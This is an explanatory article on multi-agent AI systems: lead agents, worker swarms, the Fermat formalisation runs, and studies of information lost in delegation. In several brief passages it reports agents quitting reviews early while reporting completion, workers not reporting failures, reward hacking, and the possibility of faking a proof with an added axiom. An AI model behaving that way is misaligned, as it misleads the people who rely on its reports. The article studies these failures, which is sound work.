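By mid-2026 Anthropic was recommending orchestration partly to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a setup in which Claude Fable 5 plans the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 workers carry it out. On BrowseComp, this setup achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost, whereas the 2025 team of agents had outperformed its strong model working alone. The tests and models differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but the reason for using workers had clearly changed.

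Together, these results suggest that much of the 90.2% improvement came from using more tokens and doing more searches, and that separate context windows were mainly a way to make this possible. Nobody has published a test that would settle the question by comparing the 2025 team of agents with a single agent that had the same token budget, the same tools and some way to clear its context window.

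### Kimi's trained lead agent

Anthropic wrote its rules for delegation into a prompt, whereas Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, trained its lead agent to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) introduced the resulting system as Agent Swarm, which splits a task into subtasks and runs them at the same time.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward for good results. The lead agent's possible actions include starting a worker. It may learn the bad habit of doing everything itself, or of starting pointless workers to collect a reward for parallel work. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*, a review of the model, Moonshot added extra rewards early in training to counter both habits, then reduced them to zero so that only success at the task counted.

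Moonshot also tracks "critical steps", the steps in the longest chain that must happen in order. If the lead agent takes 4 steps and five workers then take 10 each at the same time, the total is 54 steps, of which 14 are critical. Extra workers with nothing useful to do raise the total without shortening the chain. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that on large searches, the swarm takes 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent does.

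Moonshot's accuracy figures raise the same question as Anthropic's. On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But Hugging Face points out that Qwen3.5, a rival Chinese model, reportedly scored 78.6% without a swarm, using a method that discards old material from the context window. Qwen3.5 may be the better model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the swarm, but it does show that a model can reach that score without one.

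Outsiders cannot check how much the training contributed, because the details needed to reproduce it are not public. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, names Kimi as the only industrial system it covers whose developers openly report training an orchestrator this way.

Agent Swarm gives the user files as well as a report. In one of Kimi's examples, workers collect more than 200 essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, sort them into six folders by topic and write a summary. This is the stronger form of saving files, because the workers keep the sources themselves and the user can compare any essay with the summary. The user cannot tell from the folders which essays the workers failed to find. The newer K2.6 version can use up to 300 workers, and when a run is that large, few users will open more than a sample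 of the files.

### Should agents share their full records?

The day before Anthropic published its account of Research, Walden Yan gave the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argues that agents should share their full records and not just individual messages (Yan, 2025).

Yan's example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. One worker is told to build the background and another to build the bird. The first misunderstands and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves very differently from the one in the original game, and the lead agent has to combine the two. Giving both workers the original request would help, but in a real system the request is usually part of a long conversation, and any detail in it might matter.

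Even two workers with the whole conversation can produce a bird and a background in clashing styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan draws a second principle from this, that actions carry implicit decisions and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. A worker that draws a pipe has chosen a style, whether or not it reports the choice. Yan's default is a single agent that does everything in order. For very long tasks, a second model can compress the history into key details, events and decisions, which Yan admits is hard to get right. Hand-off loss can therefore occur in this design too, when the agent's history is compressed.

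The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic warned that multi-agent systems were poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies, including most programming. Yan accepted Claude Code's workers in June 2025 because they answered questions and usually wrote no code. Reading is safer to divide among workers than writing, because workers that read different pages do not have to make their results fit together.

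By April 2026 Cognition was using several agents itself. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes setups in which many agents contribute ideas but only one writes. In one, a review agent checks Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which is an exception to the 2025 principle. Because it has to reason from the code alone, it can question an instruction that the first agent followed, and it overlooks less because its context is short. The coding agent still needs the full conversation to decide which of the reviewer's findings conflict with what the user asked for.

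In another setup, a cheaper model consults a stronger one on difficult points. Cognition still found it best to give the stronger model a copy of the cheaper one's entire context. The problem was that SWE-1.5, Cognition's own small model, was not good enough at knowing when to consult the stronger model or what to ask.

Devin can now also act as a manager that splits a large programming task among child Devins and reports back. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions despite knowing little about the code, and they overestimated what information the children could see. By default, the children did not send the manager discoveries that other children needed. Yan reports work on all of these problems and lists the last among those still open. A human supervisor can at least inspect the code, where a changed line remains visible even if the manager's report omits it. A research report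 has no such record of the web pages that a worker read and ignored.

In *Building agents* (October 2026), Anthropic moved in the other direction, advising companies to fold many of their workers back into the main agent. It describes firms that give each department its own worker until the system resembles the company's organisation chart. In comparisons across several customers, a single agent that loaded sets of instructions ("skills") as needed frequently produced better results than a team, often faster and at lower cost. Anthropic would keep workers for much the same reasons as in its earlier guide, but a crowded context now counts as a reason only if it does measurable harm. It still cites its own Research system as a good use of workers.

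The evidence comes from unnamed customers, in an article that also promotes Anthropic's migration kit. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the advice, reports that one customer measured roughly twice the speed of its earlier agent team. It adds that an independent tester, Vals AI, found hardly any improvement from agent teams at much higher cost. Merging agents into one can also introduce errors. In one customer-support example, the merged agent answered a question about a delivery date by itself. The old system would have taken longer because it passed such questions to a shipping specialist, but that specialist would have looked the date up.

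For the bicycle maker, much of the dispute depends on which way information travels. Suppose the conversation with the manager runs to 2,000 tokens. Copying it to all five workers would add 10,000 tokens, 2% of what they go on to read, and would give each of them the 400-frame limit. Yan's 2025 advice is therefore easy to follow when information goes from the lead agent to the workers. It is harder to follow in the other direction, because the workers' full records would add 500,000 tokens to the lead agent's context window, and the lead agent may overlook the footnote among them. Sending a summary instead would add fewer tokens, but the summary may omit the footnote.

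## What does a person see when one lead directs a thousand agents?

With a thousand workers, even summaries are too much for a lead agent to read. If 999 workers each returned 1,000 tokens, their reports would come to about a million tokens and fill Claude Fable 5.2's entire context window. Anthropic ran a team of this size in November 2026 and gave it a shared database and a shared store of files, so that results did not all have to pass through the lead. In 28.7 hours the team wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. (Larger teams exist. OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.)

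### The September proof

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had found. The proof is 129 pages long and, like most proofs written for people, skips steps that experts find obvious. Formalising it means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that software can check it. Mathematicians expected this to take years.

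In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete formalisation of the theorem, written by dozens of Claude agents in 11 days. Several early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded once they moved to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements an agent has split it into. Any agent can use the graph to look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, agents can also search the statements in ordinary language and reuse a result instead of proving it again. The only human direction was occasional instructions from Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon.

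### The November run

In the second run described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) removed both Prove2Me and the researcher's direction.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | one third as many |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | one seventh as long |
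| Coordination | Prove2Me | general-purpose database and file store |
| Direction from a person during the run | occasional | none |

The team had 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Anthropic also supplied the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) that the September team had already proved. The newer team therefore started with part of the earlier work, and it also had a newer model, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from how the agents organised themselves.

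Anthropic imposed no structure except a hierarchy of one lead and 999 workers. It told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the workers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch of a Git repository, which stores successive versions of a set of files. A worker with a finished proof submitted it to the main branch, where an automatic grader checked it. During the run the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

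The lead spent the first ten minutes creating five database tables for task assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work, according to a Russian account of the results, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). It then put 16 or 17 workers on each statement. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements, and workers had judged 47 others too hard for the time available. The lead set those aside and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. When it returned to the harder statements, workers gradually began creating and taking subtasks without waiting for the lead.

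The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. Once little else remained, the lead assigned about 750 workers to it. They split any piece that was too large into smaller ones that several workers could prove at the same time, which produced a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They completed the theorem after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

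The ten levels are levels of tasks, and the team had only one lead. In a hierarchy of agents ten levels deep, each level would summarise the one below and could lose details. In the Langlands–Tunnell tree, a worker that proved a subtask left a formal statement and its proof in the repository, and a worker on the task above could use that statement unchanged.

### A record that nobody can read in full

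A shared repository keeps the finished work instead of a summary, so an agent that needs a detail hours later can still look it up. The output files that Anthropic suggests research workers save do the same.

The database is a less complete record because it contains only what the agents chose to write there. Each note is a short worker report, with the same risk of hand-off loss. A worker that spent an hour on a failed approach might leave a careful description, a single line or nothing. If it leaves only a line or nothing, another worker may try the same approach.

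No agent could have read everything the team wrote. The team produced about two billion output tokens, a third of the six billion. That is two million per agent on average, or about twice what fits in a million-token context window. The proof takes up a seventh of the 13 million lines, or almost 1.9 million. A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need about three weeks to read it, and that excludes the notes, plans and failed attempts.

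An agent or a person can instead search the record. A database query can count the unproved statements or list the subtasks that nobody has taken, and the result does not depend on how the lead summarises the work. But whoever writes the query has to know what to look for. A supervisor who asked for all unfinished subtasks would see every entry marked unfinished but miss a problem that no worker had entered.

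### Trusting the proof without the report

Lean accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already checked. The grader ran this check on every submission, so a statement could not count as proved just because a worker reported that it had finished. Even if the lead's final report had been full of mistakes about who did what, the theorem would still have been proved. Information lost in hand-offs could waste the agents' time, but it could not make Lean accept an invalid step.

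Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalising Fermat's Last Theorem wrote by mistake that n must be greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number meets both conditions, so the statement would be true only because it covers no cases. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, even if the result were named "Fermat's Last Theorem". For the September proof, Anthropic used a comparator, a program that confirmed the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. A mathematician can read that statement far more quickly than 13 million lines.

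People need to inspect the intermediate statements this way only if they want to use them elsewhere. If an agent had given the name "Langlands–Tunnell" to something weaker than the textbook theorem, the final result would still be sound as long as Lean accepted every step leading to it. In November the agents had fewer chances to make this kind of mistake because Anthropic supplied the 60 statements and their definitions at the start.

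A person also needs to know what the proof assumes. A Lean file can add axioms, so an agent could in principle "prove" a theorem by declaring it an axiom. The September proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The checking software can have faults too. In the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's core briefly caused Lean to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*.

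The agents' reports still influenced how the work went. The lead postponed 47 statements because workers had judged them too hard, and the estimate of less than 1% for Langlands–Tunnell looks badly wrong in hindsight. A proof checker catches a false claim of success, but not a false claim that a task is hopeless. A supervisor who believed the estimate and stopped the run would not have learned that the team could finish. A correct proof also doesn't show how the agents behaved while writing it, so Anthropic relied on isolated machines and automatic monitoring for that.

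A machine-checked proof may also leave its readers without an understanding of why the theorem is true. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the view of Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem. He thinks the September result shows what formalisation can now do but teaches us nothing about mathematics. Anthropic published a written walk-through with the September proof and does not think formal proofs should replace explanations that people can follow. Readers need the walk-through to understand the argument, but they don't have to rely on it to be confident that the theorem is true.

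### An operating system and a compiler

A checker can't verify an operating system by confirming a single statement. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype of one from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 workers, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has file storage, windows, a login screen, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* adds that it has Claude built in.

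A person can inspect such a system by using it, for example by starting the laptop, logging in and saving a file. That would not show whether an intruder could get past the login screen or whether the file would survive a power cut. The workers' tests may cover these cases, but if the same team of agents writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will pass. Mediasat and TechRadar list the system's features but none of its faults.

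The faults of an earlier project are much better documented. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The team had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared Git repository, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

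Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of the effort into the tests and the agents' environment, because agents given a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. This meant finding good test suites, watching for the agents' mistakes and writing tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block changes that damaged working code.

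The kernel was harder to test because it is one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the agents' compiler built the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in the files from the agents' compiler, and repeating the test with fewer of those files narrowed it down. This let different agents work on different bugs.

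Someone who only watched Linux start would have a wrong idea of what the agents had built. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, the agents' compiler relies on GCC for one early stage of start-up, which Carlini calls cheating. Its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The demonstration video also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the agents' own versions were still buggy. Even with all its optimisations switched off, GCC produces more efficient code than the agents' compiler does. Carlini, who used to test software for security holes professionally, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never verified themselves.

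The agents on this project also needed a record they could search. Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress files up to date, and they often kept lists of approaches that had failed. The test software printed only a few lines and logged the details, putting the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a simple search would find both. A person looking for the cause of a failure could use the same search.

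Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had its agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, then ran the result against millions of queries with known answers. The agents could not see the queries and did not know about the test. Every version of the new system passed them all, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Cursor also tried several kinds of reviewing agent. One read a worker's full transcript, another only its output, and another only the code. Each missed something, and combining them was more reliable. A full record helps a reviewer but does not replace a fresh look at the work, as Cognition had also found with its code reviewer.

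### Seventy planted bugs

Finding bugs in software is harder to check than building it, because a missed bug leaves nothing to inspect. In October 2026 Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a program of 116,000 lines. According to 杨 (2026), in *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*, a single agent found 14 to 27 of them per run, while a lead with a team of workers consistently found 66. The team used dynamic workflows, which can run up to 1,000 agents at once. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes a workflow as a small program with special functions for starting and coordinating workers.

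Part of the difference may arise because a single agent on a long task tends to declare it finished early. @IT's *「AIも1人作業でサボり出す」 Claude Code、3つの失敗モード* (2026) reports this tendency from Anthropic's own explanation, with the example of an agent stopping after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. A program that assigns every part of the code to some worker will not skip the last 15 items, though a worker may still review its part badly.

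Anthropic could score both designs because it had the list of planted bugs, which an ordinary supervisor doesn't have. That supervisor couldn't tell from a report of 27 bugs and a completed review that 43 remained, or from the team's report that four did. The supervisor would also have to sort real bugs from false alarms, and the published figures don't include the number of false alarms. Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026) points out that Anthropic designed the test itself and that the result may not apply to real projects.

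A bug report is easier to trust when it includes a way to reproduce the bug. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a later Anthropic test on 21 real bugs that programmers had already fixed. The model had to submit an input that made the program misbehave. The grader ran that input on the program with and without the fix, and counted the bug as found if the results differed. Anyone can repeat that comparison without relying on the model's explanation.

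The same runs turned up 316 other bugs, for which Anthropic had no answer key. A language model judged whether they were real and removed duplicates. The software's maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, which is good independent evidence that those were real. Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127 to the maintainers, who would have to examine them one by one.

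## What is lost between a worker and the lead agent?

The Lean proof checker rejects an invalid step regardless of what the agents have written to one another about it. Most teams have no such checker, so a detail lost between the lead agent and a worker can lead to a wrong answer. In 2026 researchers began to measure how often this happens by giving teams tasks with known answers and tracing errors back through the messages the agents exchanged. Losses in the brief and in the worker's report need separate treatment because a bad brief can lead a worker to do flawless work on the wrong task, but even with a good brief, a worker can report too little for the lead agent to use its work properly.

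### A missing field name

A wrong result does not by itself show that a detail was lost in the hand-off. The lead agent may never have had the detail, or the worker may have received it and made a mistake anyway. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases by tracking the exact names of data fields, which are easy to search for.

AppSci-Bench tests how well a model can build an AI agent for a business. The model interviews a simulated customer, then writes and submits the agent's software. The benchmark runs that software on new cases. In the researchers' own set-up, a lead agent conducts the interview and a worker writes the code. The worker sees only what the lead agent writes to it, and each call to the worker starts a new conversation, but files stay in a shared workspace.

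In three of the seven tasks, the finished software has to read attached documents. The lead agent is told that the contents of each document arrive in a field named file_data. If the worker doesn't learn that name, its software may look in the wrong place and never find the document. This happened in one build of a tool for spotting policy violations. The lead agent wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input", and the worker's code looked for fields named content, data and b64. The tool scored 0.37. In another build, the lead agent told the worker to decode the "file data", and the tool scored 0.50. The first tool earned more than a third of the marks without being able to read its documents, so the fault could not have been found from the score alone.

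Srivastava and colleagues audited 292 builds by seven models. They checked whether the code mentioned file_data and whether the software's answers contained the fields that the customer required. They then sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | What the record showed |
|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | The lead agent had the field name, but none of its messages to the worker contained it |
| Elicitation gap | The lead agent never obtained the field name |
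| Implementation error | The worker received the field name and still got it wrong |

The study found hand-off loss in 29 of the 292 builds (9.9%), all involving file_data. Another 25 failures concerned the fields in the software's answers, but none of these was a hand-off loss. In 19 of them the lead agent had never asked the customer, and in 6 the worker had made the mistake. Four of the seven tasks have no attachments, so a more informative rate is the 23% among the 126 builds that needed file_data. Of the 29 losses, 24 came from the policy-violation task, whose specification has no section on data formats. The specification for a task about customer calls mentions file_data, and only one build of that task lost it.

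On the policy-violation task, builds with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. The missing name probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because weak models would have built worse tools even with complete briefs. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two weakest models in the test, lost the name in 8 of 18 builds, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it.

The 9.9% is a lower bound. The audit counted an implementation error if the lead agent mentioned the field name only after the worker had written the code. It also covered only field names. A lead agent has to pass on business rules, the customer's answers and test conditions too, and these can be phrased in too many ways for a simple text search to show whether one is missing. The bicycle maker's 400-frame limit is one such detail.

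Three of the models also did the tasks in their makers' own programming tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. There the agent that wrote the code could read the specification from a file, and none of the builds failed to read attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their worker the same file. A file preserves exact names because no agent has to retype them. Anthropic's advice that workers save their output as files has the same advantage. But a file can't include requirements the lead agent never learned. The best model got only 65% of the requirements from the simulated customer, while human participants got 83%.

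### Briefs that contain too much

A lead agent can also put too much in a brief. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests for both faults without running any workers. Each of its 110 scenarios lists two to six worker roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information, and the model has to give each role exactly the pieces it needs. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which might help the lead agent but is useless to every worker. The model answers each scenario both by listing the pieces for each role and by writing the briefs. A program then searches the briefs for phrases that distinguish one piece from another.

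The 33 models in the test passed 17.2% of the time on average. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0% of the time, and the next best 42.7%. The briefs were probably better than these rates suggest, because one missing or surplus piece in any brief fails the whole scenario. With four roles and ten pieces, a model makes 40 decisions about what to include. If it got each decision right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 13% of such scenarios.

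The average response contained about 2.2 surplus pieces of information, and GPT-5.5's contained 0.5. (Sun and colleagues print the average as a leakage rate of 217.9%, but it is a count, not a proportion.) The worker still has what it needs, so surplus information is not hand-off loss, but it can distract the worker. Sun and colleagues also warn that it can enable reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a check without doing the job properly.

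Sun and colleagues' scoring rule is stricter than Walden Yan's 2025 advice to share everything, and harder to follow outside a test. They decided in advance what each role needed, but the bicycle maker's lead agent had to write its briefs before anyone knew that supplier C had a minimum order. Until then, the warehouse's size could easily have seemed unnecessary to include.

A model could do well on PerspectiveGap and still fail on AppSci-Bench. GPT-5.5 lost the field name in 4 of 18 builds, as often as Opus 4.8, which Sun and colleagues single out as weak at writing briefs. PerspectiveGap gives the model all the information in a short list, whereas AppSci-Bench requires the lead agent to remember one name through a long interview and a long set of instructions. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that weaker models fail at this.

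### The same questions with and without workers

To measure the whole exchange, from brief to worker report, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, had models answer the same questions with and without workers. They used four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The questions came from four datasets:

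- the release years of books
- the ages of Nobel laureates when they won
- countries' GDP growth rates
- the launch years of commercial products

Each dataset had older facts, which the models could have learned in training, and facts from after their training cutoffs. A request usually combined several unrelated questions, which should be easy for a team because the lead agent could give each question to a separate worker.

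Each model answered questions in four set-ups: alone from memory, alone with web search, as a lead agent that had to delegate every question, and as a lead agent that could delegate or answer from memory. The lead agent could not search the web itself. Its workers ran on the same model, started with only the brief, and returned only their final answers.

| Set-up | Accuracy, older facts | Accuracy, newer facts |
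|---|---|---|
| Alone, no tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Alone, with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did as well as a single agent with web search on older facts, but nine points worse on newer ones. It did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, better in 10 and equally well in one. Letting lead agents choose whether to delegate didn't help, partly because they answered 21% of the items from memory and were sometimes wrong.

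The largest drop came from GPT-5 on GDP growth in 2025. It scored 0.89 alone, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. On growth rates for 2019, it scored at least 0.97 in all three set-ups. GPT-5 also accounts for much of the average gap. Nine points across 16 combinations of model and dataset add up to about 144 points, and 85 of those come from GPT-5's losses on GDP and books under forced delegation. Qwen, however, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight conditions.

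Part of the gap may come from how searches and page visits were allotted rather than from lost information. The single agent had two searches and three page visits per question but could divide the total among questions as it liked, so it could use what was left from an easy question on a hard one. Each worker had only its own two searches and three page visits. The lead agent could send another worker, but that worker had to start over.

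### Three ways to lose an answer

A lead agent can put a wrong assumption in the brief it gives a worker. In one example, the requests listed book titles without saying they were books. One was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as lead agent, asked its worker for the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met". The worker answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the original question.

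A worker can find the right source and still fail to correct a mistake in the lead agent's question. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5, the lead agent, asked a worker about the most notable film or short film of that name. Although evidence of the novel appeared in the worker's search results three times, the worker guessed 1913, and GPT-5 put that in its answer.

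Such additions often help when the lead agent knows the subject. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 specified the kind of work to find in 98% of its briefs about older books, and 93% of those additions were correct, compared with only 6% for the 2026 books. GPT-5 working alone also added details to its searches, and it identified the kind of work correctly 63% of the time on the 2026 books. A single agent can also notice when its guess is wrong, because it sees the guess and the search results together.

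A worker may not report its failures to the lead agent. In one case, a lead agent told a worker to look up GDP growth on the World Bank's website. The worker couldn't open a page because of the site's policy on automated visitors. It didn't mention this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that met the same obstacle.

Refusals of this kind affected 13% of page visits by single agents and 17% to 20% of those by workers. When a question involved at least one refusal, single agents still answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% with forced delegation and 52% with optional delegation. These results fit the explanation that a single agent sees the refusal and tries elsewhere, but they don't prove it, because the questions involving refusals may not have been equally hard in each set-up.

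**A lead agent can reject a worker's correct answer.** In one case, a worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The lead agent believed the year was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

Cases like this are rare. Lead agents questioned or rejected only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct worker answers, far too few to explain a nine-point gap. They questioned or rejected 2.6% to 3.2% of all answers, so most of their objections were to wrong answers. More often, they sent another worker to redo a task that the first had answered correctly. This happened with 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. Repeating the work wastes effort, but the final answer can still be right.

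### What better instructions repaired

To try to fix unreported failures, Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to report the address of every page they could not open, then repeated the test on the 2025 GDP questions.

| Model and set-up | Before | After | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
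| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

GPT-5 recovered about a sixth of what it had lost, while gpt-oss-120b got worse. With only 30 requests, changes of eight or nine points are close to the margin of error, so even GPT-5's improvement is uncertain. A second instruction to agents was not to repeat searches in slightly different words. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

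The researchers did not test a ban on assumptions in briefs, and they doubt simple rules would work for the remaining problems. In one case the lead agent correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the worker find the right book. A rule that lead agents must accept every worker's answer would have kept *A Gathering of Shadows*, but it would also have let through the wrong answers that lead agents had caught.

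Training has had mixed results as well. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes training small models to share information in conversation. Afterwards, the models ignored one another's contributions less often and asked for clarification more often. But the share of conversations in which an agent withheld information barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%. These figures come from a language model's judgement of each conversation, not a count of withheld facts. Still, they suggest that agents can learn to use the information they receive without getting better at deciding what to pass on.

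More capable models also don't necessarily share more information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a test in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and gained nothing by withholding information. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. These agents were peers, so the result may not apply to workers that report to a lead agent.

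### When a lead agent catches mistakes

A lead agent can also remove errors before they reach the final report. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, all with the same tools and token budgets. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

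Kim and colleagues compared a design in which a lead agent checked the workers' reasoning before combining their results with one in which a program joined the results without checking them. They estimated how much errors grew as they passed through each design, setting the single agent at 1. The figure was 4.4 with a lead agent and 17.2 without one. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens the agents used, so 17.2 doesn't mean that a team made 17 times as many mistakes. Teams failed tasks 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The results show that checking workers is better than leaving them unchecked, but not that a team with a lead agent is more reliable than one agent, since 4.4 is still above the single agent's 1.

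Kim and colleagues counted "context omissions", cases in which an agent failed to use previously established information that its next step required. The baseline rate was between 15.8% and 25.2%. It fell to 8.3% with a lead agent but was 24.1% with unchecked workers. Combining several reports can therefore recover a fact that one worker overlooked, provided that another worker reported it.

The effect on finished tasks varied enormously:

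| Type of task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about the same | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Kim and colleagues classified errors using MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. MAST lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: task specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. Several match what happened in *Lost in Delegation*. The worker that said nothing about the World Bank's website withheld information, and the lead agent that insisted on 2022 ignored another agent's input.

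MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which presents a newer taxonomy for agents that keep their contexts private. The newer taxonomy adds "scope distortion", which it treats as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification. The term seems to fit the case of the novel that became a song. Such a taxonomy helps an engineer recognise a failure, but it doesn't establish how much each failure reduces accuracy.

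### Which tasks reward a lead agent

Financial analysis divides well among workers, because one can read company filings while another reads the news, but planning in Minecraft does not. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different workers, although the first two jobs didn't need separate agents.

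The studies' results may differ because of what the lead agent could check. Division alone can't explain the difference, since the questions in *Lost in Delegation* were completely independent and delegation still lowered accuracy. When workers study the same company from different sources, they may report conflicting figures, which the lead agent can notice. In *Lost in Delegation*, each answer normally came from one worker, without the searches behind it. The lead agent could compare the answer only with its own memory, which was useless for a book published after its training.

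Whether delegation helps also depends on how well a single agent already does. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent solved about 45% of the tasks. The results from *Lost in Delegation* roughly fit this. GPT-5, the best model alone, lost the most from delegation. Qwen scored below 45% alone on both sets of GDP questions and on the recent Nobel questions, and forced delegation improved all three scores. Both studies have exceptions. Forced delegation raised Claude's score on older products from 0.73 to 0.89, and adding a lead agent worsened results on the command-line tasks, although single agents solved only 34.4% of them.

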